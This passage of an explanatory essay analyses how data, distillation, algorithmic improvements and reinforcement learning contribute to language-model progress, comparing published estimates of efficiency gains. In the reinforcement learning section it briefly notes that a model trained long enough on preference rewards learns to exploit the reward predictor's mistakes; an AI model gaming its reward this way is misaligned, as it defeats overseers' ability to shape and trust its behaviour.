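A developer who has run short of good text can have a model write more. This synthetic data is most useful where a program can check it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of mathematics, where a model can produce many problems and solutions and the developer keeps only those that pass a check. Checking an answer is easier than finding one, so the examples kept are better than the model's average output. The method is harder to apply to business plans or historical writing, which no program can check reliably.

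In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can learn to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, or it can train on text the teacher has written. Training on text requires only access to the teacher's answers, which many companies sell through a public interface. According to Transformer, smaller companies can effectively multiply their compute several times this way. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax illicitly distilled its models.

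The usual example of the savings from distillation is DistilBERT, a model trained to imitate Google's language model BERT. In a newsletter on software progress, Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI infers that distillation cut training compute by a factor of thirty to forty.

The 3% figure that people quote for BERT may mistakenly come from a comparison with RoBERTa, a different model that was not DistilBERT's teacher. Analytics Vidhya's tutorial *Introduction to DistilBERT in Student Model* (2022) reports that DistilBERT trained on 8 graphics chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours, while RoBERTa trained on 1,024 chips for one day, or 24,576 chip-hours. DistilBERT therefore used 2.9% as many chip-hours as RoBERTa. The figures for parameters and capabilities do not depend on this comparison.

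Distillation is also limited. Epoch AI points out that if the largest existing model was trained with 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce its abilities with less compute, but it does not let another run of 10^25 FLOP produce a more capable model. Synthetic data filtered by an independent checker is less limited, because the checker removes the teacher model's mistakes.

### Data against models, 2019 to 2025

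Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, and Jerry Han published the most direct comparison of the effects of data and methods on 8 September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and a public text collection, from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. A recipe is the architecture, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters), the learning-rate schedule and similar settings. They then trained models that combined recipes and text from different years, such as an old recipe with new text, using up to 10^19 FLOP.

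Patel and Han compared benchmark scores rather than losses because the training text varied. They used OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions, and converted the gains in score into equivalent increases in training compute. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data were equivalent to 12.0 times as much compute, or 1.51× a year. Six years of better model recipes were equivalent to 3.7 times as much, or 1.24× a year.

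They summarise this as 3.24 times more gain from data, which is the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7. But these factors multiply, so orders of magnitude are the better comparison. Data contributed 1.08 orders of magnitude and models 0.57, so data's share was about two-thirds. That still supports the heading "mostly data", but by a smaller margin than the ratio suggests.

Patel and Han also conclude that the two gains are mostly independent, so better text helps about equally whatever the recipe. In their grid of scores at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, a model that adds a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variance. They acknowledge that benchmark scores are noisy, so the remaining 12% may reflect both real interactions and chance.

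Patel and Han's rate for both improvements together is 1.57× a year, which compounds to about 15× over six years. Multiplying the two headline figures, 12.0× and 3.7×, gives about 44×, which overstates the joint gain threefold. The figures could be multiplied only if the gains were also independent in terms of compute.

Both results can be true, because gains that add in benchmark points need not multiply in compute. In an invented example, a model with the old text and recipe scores 30, and would score 32 with ten times the compute and 36 with a hundred times. Better text or a better recipe alone also raises the score to 32, so each has the same effect as ten times the compute. If their effects add perfectly, the two together give 34. The old combination would reach 34 with about 30 times the compute, which is less than the 100 times expected from multiplying the two gains. This shortfall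 arises when scores rise slowly at first and then faster, as they may when small models are still close to guessing. Noise could also account for some of it. Either way, we can infer little from the 88% about how the gains combine in compute.

The experiment's small scale is a more serious limitation. The largest of these runs used 10^19 FLOP, and the reference model from the earlier sections needs 120,000 times as much. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has that many tokens, so a run of this size would show the benefit of cleaner and better-chosen text but hardly any benefit from having more of it.

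Patel and Han give two reasons why data may matter less in large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may train on it without much harm. Frontier models also train on so many tokens that aggressive filtering would mean repeating the same text dozens of times.

The experiment probably understates the value of model research too. Much of that research was meant to keep large runs from failing or to make them affordable. Better placement of normalisation layers and better starting values for the parameters keep training stable, mixture-of-experts designs reduce the computation per token, and FlashAttention makes the attention calculation faster on real chips. A run of 10^19 FLOP would rarely have failed without these improvements, so the experiment shows little of their benefit.

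The choice of benchmarks may also favour data, because a filter that selects text for improving models' performance on one test will do well on similar tests. But Patel and Han did not study synthetic data, which developers now use widely and which could increase data's share. The experiment is good evidence that better text outweighed better recipes in small models. For frontier models, it is still unclear which matters more, let alone by how much.

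### Is "algorithmic progress" mostly data progress?

Beren Millidge had argued for much the same conclusion before the experiment. He is the chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). He objects that forecasters often estimate how much of AI's improvement came from extra compute and call the rest "algorithmic progress", although the rest also includes every improvement in the data.

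Millidge thinks data accounts for much of the recent progress in AI. He says few purely algorithmic changes of recent years had a large effect, and those that did, such as reinforcement learning with checkable answers, depended heavily on suitable training material. He says Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3 have nearly the same architecture and training set-up, yet Qwen3 performs far better, which he attributes almost entirely to its larger and more carefully targeted data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering text.

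Spending on data also supports this view. Epoch AI, which considers Millidge's argument the best one for it, notes that the data-labelling company Surge AI had more than $1 billion in revenue and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. It adds that models improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and that better data explains this more easily than methods whose benefit depends on larger training runs.

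Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* adds an argument based on how quickly competitors catch up. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers and training on them (distillation), but they cannot copy its training settings or small architectural refinements that way. Patel reasons that catching up would take longer if those refinements had produced most of the progress. This reasoning holds only if rivals cannot discover such refinements themselves or learn them from published papers. Epoch AI also cautions that distillation is only part of the reason Chinese developers have caught up.

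The Qwen3 comparison also has a weakness, because Qwen3's training text was larger as well as better targeted, and extra tokens count as ordinary scale. More broadly, Epoch AI notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very rapid efficiency gains, so such data cannot be the whole explanation. An earlier decomposition by Epoch AI's own researchers attributed most of the gain to more efficient use of data, but small changes in the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. Epoch AI concludes that data quality and a few methods that help more at larger scale both played an important part, but that neither explanation quite fits the numbers.

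Another objection is that targeted data may raise test scores more than general ability. Millidge himself compares the process to coaching a child obsessively for one exam. If targeted data only raised test scores, some "data progress" would not reflect greater general ability. But in the conversation with Patel, he says models are unlikely to stay good only at what people put into benchmarks and training environments, because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation to other tasks.

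Measuring loss instead of benchmark scores would not settle the dispute, as OpenAI's figures illustrate. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's code. That loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

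OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute. But a model trained on more code will also predict code better, even if nothing else about it has improved. OpenAI acknowledges that predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data, and that differences in data mixtures make it hard to compare developers. The published losses therefore cannot show how much of the recent gain came from data.

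### Scale, algorithm or a third input

Adding more text of the same kind is scale under any definition, since it raises D in the formula 6ND. Filtering, mixing and ordering the data don't change 6ND, though running classifiers and proxy models takes a modest amount of extra compute. If scale and algorithms are the only two categories, these methods therefore have to count as algorithms. Epoch AI groups algorithms and data together as "software progress", while Millidge would count compute, algorithms and data separately.

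Millidge's division is more useful for forecasting, because data and algorithms improve in different ways. A better optimiser can help with every subject at once and costs nothing to reuse, but developers have to buy expert data subject by subject. Patel describes job listings for specialists who convert old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers who write realistic securities filings. Developers can also improve their data only so much by filtering a fixed internet. If synthetic data cannot add to what the internet provides, progress in pre-training could stall even while research on architectures continues.

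Data is still not fully separate from algorithms and compute. A quality classifier is an algorithm, and Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of using compute to find good training examples. On that description, some of the data is a product of compute the developer used earlier.

This is hardest to see with distillation, where a large model helps to produce a small one. Epoch AI notes that estimates of training compute usually leave out the large model. The small model then looks remarkably efficient, and the apparent saving in compute is counted as software progress.

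Suppose the reference model, which took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, acts as a teacher and generates 1 trillion tokens of training text for a student with 6 billion parameters. Training the student takes 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3% of the teacher's training compute. Generating the text takes another 2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than five times as much as training the student. With the teacher's training included, the total is 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about forty times the figure normally reported for the student. A developer starting without a teacher needs the full amount. If the teacher already exists, a competitor needs only 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, most of it for generating the text, which the competitor may pay the teacher's owner to do.

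## Algorithmic gains and "effective compute"

Patel and Han valued six years of better training text at 12.0 times as much compute. Such a factor is a compute-equivalent gain. It lets researchers compare improvements as different as a new architecture, a better optimiser and cleaner text. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function of scale. Suppose an old training method reaches a certain loss with compute C, and a new method reaches the same loss with a smaller amount, C_new. The gain of the new method at that scale is

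f(C) = C / C_new

Effective compute is a run's actual compute multiplied by this gain. It is the compute the old method would have needed for the same result. If a new method has a gain of 3, the reference model's 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP count as 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute. The figure is meaningful only if the old method is specified.

### A sideways shift or a steeper slope

Most estimates replace the function f(C) with a single number, which is correct only if the new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the new curve would then be the old one shifted sideways. But a new method can also make the curve steeper by changing the exponent of the scaling law, in which case the gain grows with compute.

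The table compares two hypothetical methods. One always needs a tenth of the old method's compute. The other has an exponent one-third larger than the old method's and matches it at 10^18 FLOP.

| Compute with the old method (FLOP) | Needed after a sideways shift | Gain | Needed with a steeper slope | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 10^17 | 10× | 10^18 | 1× |
| 10^20 | 10^19 | 10× | 3.2 × 10^19 | 3.2× |
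| 10^22 | 10^21 | 10× | 10^21 | 10× |
| 10^24 | 10^23 | 10× | 3.2 × 10^22 | 32× |
| 10^26 | 10^25 | 10× | 10^24 | 100× |

A researcher who compared the methods only at 10^22 FLOP could not tell them apart. At 10^16 FLOP the steeper method would need three times as much compute as the old one, so a laboratory that tested ideas only at that scale would reject it.

An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain changes with compute, and that gain can shrink as well as grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study claiming that filtering the training text helps at small compute budgets but does harm at sufficiently large ones.

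### Estimates from existing models

Nobody can rerun the history of AI with one input held fixed, so most estimates start from models that already exist. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gathered published and new results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The results measured loss on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of English text. They took the Chinchilla formula and replaced N and D with effective values that grow with the date of publication:

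N_eff = N × e^(a × years)

D_eff = D × e^(b × years)

If a and b are above zero, a 2020 model counts as larger and as trained on more text than an identical 2015 model. The fitted values of a and b are the ones that best explain why newer models have lower losses than expected from their size and data. Because compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate a + b.

By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×). Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend gives a total gain of about 22,000×, while real compute grew about a million-fold.

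Ho and colleagues advised caution about the total. No comparison in their data showed a gain of even 10,000×, and they expected some recent methods to bring little or no benefit in small models. They also tried formulas in which the exponents changed over time, and these fitted almost as well, so the historical record hardly distinguishes a sideways shift from a steeper slope. It also can't separate better methods from better data, since both lower the loss for a given N and D.

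In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) raised a more basic objection. The formula assumes that all models from the same year use equally good methods, but some developers have better methods than others. Developers also have some idea of how good their methods are when they decide how much data and compute to use. If those with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to data and so underestimates progress in methods. But a developer with better methods may be able to outperform its rivals with less data, in which case the fit overestimates progress.

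The error could be large. Experiments that hold the method fixed, including the corrected Chinchilla fit, put the exponent for data at about 0.37, while the fit to historical models gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is divided by this exponent, so a first-pass correction cuts the rate to about a ninth. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would rise from eight months to six years.

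Whitfill doesn't claim that much, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho's team attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data. Whitfill also simulated the bias, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when data size and quality of method had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He recommends experiments in which researchers assign compute or methods at random.

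Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with part of this problem. They first placed 179 models on a common scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Models in a family share a training recipe, so differences between them should reflect compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

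The result depends heavily on k. If extra compute brings less benefit, better methods must explain more of the observed progress. Llama 2 alone implies a gain of 4× a year and Llama 3.1 implies 20×, and statistical error widens the range to between 1× and 50×. Each estimate uses only four models. The calculation also uses the same k for every method, so it assumes that better methods shift the line relating performance to compute sideways without changing its slope. Ho's team acknowledges this assumption but did not have enough data to test it.

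The measured rate of progress also depends on the performance target. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated that the compute needed to train an image classifier halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, every 5.4 months for 84%, and every 0.67 months (about twenty days) for 88%.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a weak model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. They add that a fuller account would also have to cover practical capabilities and scale-dependence.

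| Estimate | Basis | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Losses of 231 models, with a time trend | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores, with k from the Llama families | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Training time to match GPT-2's loss | 2.5× | Not given |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Personal judgement, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

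The lead author on the 2024 and 2025 studies gave the last estimate in an Epoch AI newsletter article on software progress. He also reports that updated data widened the 2024 interval to 1.5× to 64× a year. He still finds rapid progress likely, because several approaches and individual comparisons point to it. For example, the small open model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on the MMLU exam with about the same training compute, which suggests a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

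But Ho finds his own figure puzzling. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods and data about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

### Testing the components one at a time

Researchers can address the puzzle more directly with experiments, putting an old component back into a new model to see how much less efficient the model becomes. Gundlach's team did this with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. They measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats.

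No single change produced a twofold gain. Applying normalisation (a step that keeps the model's internal values in a stable range) before each layer instead of after it gained 87%. Using the optimiser AdamW instead of a simpler one gained 67%. A newer way of encoding the position of each word gained 44%, and a newer activation function (the step that makes each layer non-linear) gained 17%. The choice among common learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

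Multiplying the separate gains overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues put back four old components at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, although the individual tests implied a factor of 3.55. This is probably because the parts of a modern design suit each other. They compare it to fitting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform far worse than in a Model T.

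They also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a leading type of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. At a loss of 5.3, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9×, less than the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Published estimates for three changes the team did not test (mixture-of-experts designs, better text and better ways of dividing text into tokens) bring the total to about 76×. The 2024 study's figure of 22,000× is still about 290 times larger.

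### LSTMs and Transformers at different scales

To see whether scale could explain the gap, Gundlach's team trained both architectures at a range of sizes, with up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. The fitted curves are

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067

The Transformer's exponent is larger, so its advantage grows with compute. The advantage was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a loss of 4.4. Given the two exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. A Transformer with the four old components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, so the gains from replacing them appear to be nearly constant as compute grows.

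The earlier historical fit, published by Ho's team in 2024, could not have found this pattern because it modelled the switch to Transformers as a fixed percentage cut in reducible loss. The team estimated a gain of 7.2× (interval 3.3× to 45.7×) for a budget of 10^25 FLOP, and almost the same gain, 6.6×, for 10^22 FLOP.

Another scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and training data. Developers switched from the split Kaplan and colleagues had recommended to the Chinchilla rule, and got a lower loss from the same budget without a new architecture. The gain is small near the scale of Kaplan's experiments and grows beyond it, because Kaplan's rule leaves models shorter of text as they get larger. The formula in Gundlach and colleagues gives a gain of 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4× at 10^22 and 18× at 10^24. The 2024 study estimated a gain of 2× to 4× for the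 leading models of its time, which Epoch AI equates with 8 to 16 months of ordinary algorithmic progress.

These figures depend on the version of the Chinchilla formula. Gundlach's team used DeepMind's original coefficients, which Besiroglu and colleagues showed to be faulty. With the corrected coefficients, the same calculation gives a gain that still grows with scale, but more slowly: 1.1× at 10^20 FLOP, 2.2× at 10^22 and about 8× at 10^24.

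### Reconstructing the total

Gundlach's team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as the compute of a notable model in 2023, and combined all the gains. The total relative to an LSTM was 3,360×. (An earlier version of the paper had a higher figure, which some commentators still quote.)

| Change | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
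| From Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| Scale-independent changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

These factors multiply, like Patel and Han's, so their shares are based on logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes contribute 2.55 + 0.57 = 3.12 out of 3.53, or 88%. Their combined factor of about 1,309 is only 39% of 3,360, but that percentage is misleading because it would leave 61% for the other changes, which together improved efficiency by just 2.6×.

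The faulty Chinchilla coefficients affect how the 88% divides between the two changes. With the corrected formula, the switch to the Chinchilla rule would be worth 2.4× at this budget instead of 3.7×, and the switch from LSTMs would be worth about 550× instead of 352×. The total would not change, because the team's experiments compared LSTMs with well-balanced Transformers, and the intermediate Kaplan stage comes from a calculation.

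Gundlach's team compares its total of 3,360× with the 22,000× of the 2024 study and finds a remaining gap of 6.5×. It suggests that better data, better tokenisation or many small innovations could explain it. But the comparison understates the gap, because the 3,360× covers eleven years, from 2012 to 2023, at about 2.1× a year, whereas the 22,000× starts in 2014. Halving the required compute every eight months for eleven years would give about 93,000×, and the gap would be nearly 28×.

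The chosen budget is also small for 2023. Nesov's estimate for GPT-4, released that year, is about 1,500 times as high. If the fitted curves still held at that scale, the scale-dependent gains in the largest models would be much greater than the table shows.

The study's main weakness is that its curves may not hold beyond the range it tested. The largest LSTM was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which by the 6ND rule took about 10^17 FLOP. The reconstruction extends that curve by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI objects that the scale-dependence might itself change with scale. Even the 29× figure requires a short extrapolation, since an LSTM would need roughly 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4.

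Extrapolating this far greatly magnifies small errors in the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues kept the curves fixed at the losses measured at 10^16 FLOP and made the difference between the exponents 25% larger or smaller, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. They also acknowledge that researchers have put far less work into scaling LSTMs than Transformers, and that better settings might narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes kept the largest share in their sensitivity tests, so the study supports that ranking more strongly than any particular multiplier.

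The reconstruction may also understate how much algorithmic gains depend on scale, because it treats the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2×. Forethought cites two later studies in which this gain grows with compute, though their estimates of its size differ. One gives 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20 FLOP.

### Why the measured rate depends on the baseline

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a developer who switches from LSTMs to Transformers and afterwards only increases compute. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018, a measurement against the LSTM will show a further tenfold gain over those seven years. That is about 39% a year, although in this scenario nobody has improved the method since 2018.

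Gundlach's team gives a similar example with its own curves, using a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers whose training compute grows 4.1× a year, the historical rate. Measured against LSTMs, the efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year. But the same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, in which every parameter is active, so their efficiency does not grow by that measure.

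A rate such as "3× a year" is incomplete without a baseline. Progress measured against an old baseline can be fast even if current developers would not notice it. The gain from a scale-independent improvement does not grow as models get larger. If a new optimiser needs half as much compute as the one it replaces at every scale, its gain over that optimiser stays at 2×.

Developers with less compute also gained less from the same published ideas. Gundlach's team estimates that the total gain at the small scale of 10^16 FLOP could be as low as 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would bring in computer hardware over ten years.

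### Training efficiency and cheaper serving

Claims about "algorithmic efficiency" also confuse the compute needed to train a model with the cost of running one at a given level of quality. Byrnes compares three well-known figures that nearly agree. Two are for training: the eight-month halving time and a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The third, a separate finding by Gundlach's group of about 3× a year after adjusting for hardware prices, is for running a model.

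Byrnes thinks the fall in running costs comes mostly from distillation, in which small models are trained on the outputs of large ones and so improve as the large ones do. Distillation makes answers cheaper, but that does not mean anyone could have trained the original large model with less compute.

One kind of efficiency can improve while the other worsens. In the earlier example of over-training, the smaller model took less compute to run but two and a half times as much to train. Over-training therefore had a compute-equivalent gain of 0.4 in training, which is a loss of efficiency.

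Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, all improvements to the core learning method since 2018 amount to less than 10×, or about 30% a year. He counts data, methods for handling long texts and hardware-specific engineering separately, and notes that he has no experience training language models.

He checks this view against nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, so the cost fell by a factor of about 600. Byrnes suggests a possible breakdown:

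- 6× from cheaper hardware
- 5× from better learning methods
- 2.5× from engineering for the particular chips
- 8× from better data

If these rough guesses are about right, better learning methods account for only a quarter of the fall, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Byrnes also warns against counting the same improvement twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more chips, and the larger number is harder to coordinate, so the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company might record this as a 1.5× algorithmic gain and also count the full increase in chips as growth in compute. Multiplying the two would exaggerate the growth in effective compute, since the engineers only restored the original 60%. Counting the operations the chips actually performed avoids this mistake.

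### Dividing the credit

A scale-dependent gain creates a difficulty that better measurement cannot remove. Suppose developers began with the old method at 10^18 FLOP and ended with the hypothetical steeper-slope method at 10^24 FLOP. The old method would need 10^26 FLOP to match the final model, so effective compute has grown by eight orders of magnitude, while real compute has grown by six.

How much of the eight orders of magnitude came from scaling depends on which change is counted first. If compute grows first, it contributes six orders of magnitude, and the switch of method then contributes two. If the switch comes first, it contributes nothing, because the two methods are equally good at 10^18 FLOP, and the growth in compute then accounts for all eight. Both accounts are arithmetically correct, because two of the eight orders of magnitude required both changes.

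A Shapley value, from game theory, resolves this by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. Compute receives the average of six and eight, which is seven, and the method receives the average of two and zero, which is one. This divides the shared gain equally between them. That is a reasonable convention if one needs a single figure, but it does not show what caused the gain, since the new method would have contributed nothing without the extra compute.

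The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the improvement in language models among four factors: more parameters, more data, and more efficient use of each. It attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to scaling and 5% to 40% to better methods. Scaling's share depended clearly on the starting point, rising from 81% when GPT-3 was compared with a 2012 recurrent network to 93% when it was compared with a 2018 Transformer.

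The split also depends on the unit, and these percentages are shares of the fall in perplexity. When Ho's team instead divided the growth in effective compute between 2014 and 2023, real compute accounted for slightly under two-thirds. The underlying formula also assumes that better methods have the same multiplying effect at every scale, so the Shapley calculation could not reveal a gain that appears only in large models. The overlap it divided came from the shape of the loss curve, where each improvement leaves less loss for the others to remove.

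Scaling and methods are also hard to separate because compute helps researchers find better methods. An idea whose benefit grows quickly with compute may look useless in a small trial. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, said in an interview that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the Transformer earlier, even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM with the compute available in 2026. On that view, some of the progress counted as ingenuity in historical estimates depended on growth in compute, which helped researchers recognize the good ideas.

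Narrower questions have definite answers, at least in principle, such as how much compute a method saves at a given budget, or how much progress there would have been if budgets had stayed fixed. Forethought addressed the second question using figures from the earlier version of Gundlach's paper. As compute rose between 2017 and 2025, measured efficiency doubled about every 7 months. If budgets had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that slower progress would have come from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

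## Reinforcement learning after pre-training

The formula 6ND counts only the compute used in pre-training, when a model learns from existing text. Since 2024, developers have also used growing amounts of compute for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) write in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that this stage took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. They add that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between two of its early reasoning models, o1 and o3.

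### Attempt, check, reinforce

On checkable tasks, such as maths and programming problems, one training step goes as follows:

1. The model makes several separate attempts at each problem. Khatri and colleagues normally used 16.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software subtracts the average reward for that problem from the reward of each attempt. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt scores +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25.
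4. The software adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in attempts with positive scores become more probable and those in attempts with negative scores become less probable.

The adjusted model then tries the next batch of problems. Khatri's team had about 53,000 maths problems, so using more compute meant going through the same problems several times, with new attempts on each pass.

If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. A network with random parameters would almost never solve a maths problem, which is why pre-training comes first.

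Reinforcement learning also takes more compute per token than pre-training, because the model has to write its own training material. Writing a token takes about 2N FLOP and learning from it another 6N, for a total of 8N, compared with 6N in pre-training. The difference in chip time is larger because, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains, a chip that generates long texts is limited by its memory speed, so much of its arithmetic capacity goes unused.

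Developers also use reinforcement learning for preference training, which mainly shapes behaviour, such as tone, willingness to follow instructions and refusal of harmful requests. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. Preference training is harder to scale up because a model that trains for long enough learns to exploit the predictor's mistakes. A program that checks a sum is much harder to exploit, so further training can keep improving the model's ability.

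### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri's team wanted to know whether this kind of training follows a scaling law. They measured the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that are right, on 1,000 problems they had held back from training. Since a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, they fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, C is the compute used for it, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

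In an invented example, R₀ is 20%, A is 60% and B is 1. The pass rate is then 23.6% at a tenth of C_mid, 40% at C_mid, 56.4% at ten times C_mid and 59.6% at a hundred times C_mid. The first two tenfold increases in compute each add about 16 points, and the third adds only 3.

The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The longest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, used 100,000. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of that run, and its extension closely matched the rest. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 hours and successfully predicted the results up to 45,000.

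The ceiling depended on the training method. In one comparison, using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer attempts slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs fell behind in long ones, so the benefit of a method can depend on scale in reinforcement learning too. The larger starting model surpassed the smaller one's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

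These predictions extend only two or three times beyond the fitted data, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also tested other subjects. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on maths alone and another on maths with some coding. After 200 steps, they fitted an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, then continued training to 350 steps, which nearly doubled the compute.

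Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. Afterwards the maths-only model stayed closer to the straight line, while the other model levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for maths but less reliable for coding and planning. The middle of an S-curve looks straight on a logarithmic axis, so a developer may not know how close the ceiling is until the run approaches it.

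OpenAI's published charts appear to show this straight middle section. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reads the charts as showing that o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from about 33% to 66% as reinforcement learning compute increased 100-fold. On another version of the test, scores across o1 and o3 rose from about 26% to 88% as this compute increased 10,000-fold. Both gains are roughly 16 percentage points per tenfold increase.

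Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cautions against relying on these slopes because they come from few data points and the original o1 chart has no numbers on its compute axis. The slope also depends on the method. Epoch AI notes that the recipe from Khatri's team improved more than twice as steeply as an older standard one, although with much less compute than OpenAI used.

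### Dividing a budget between the two stages

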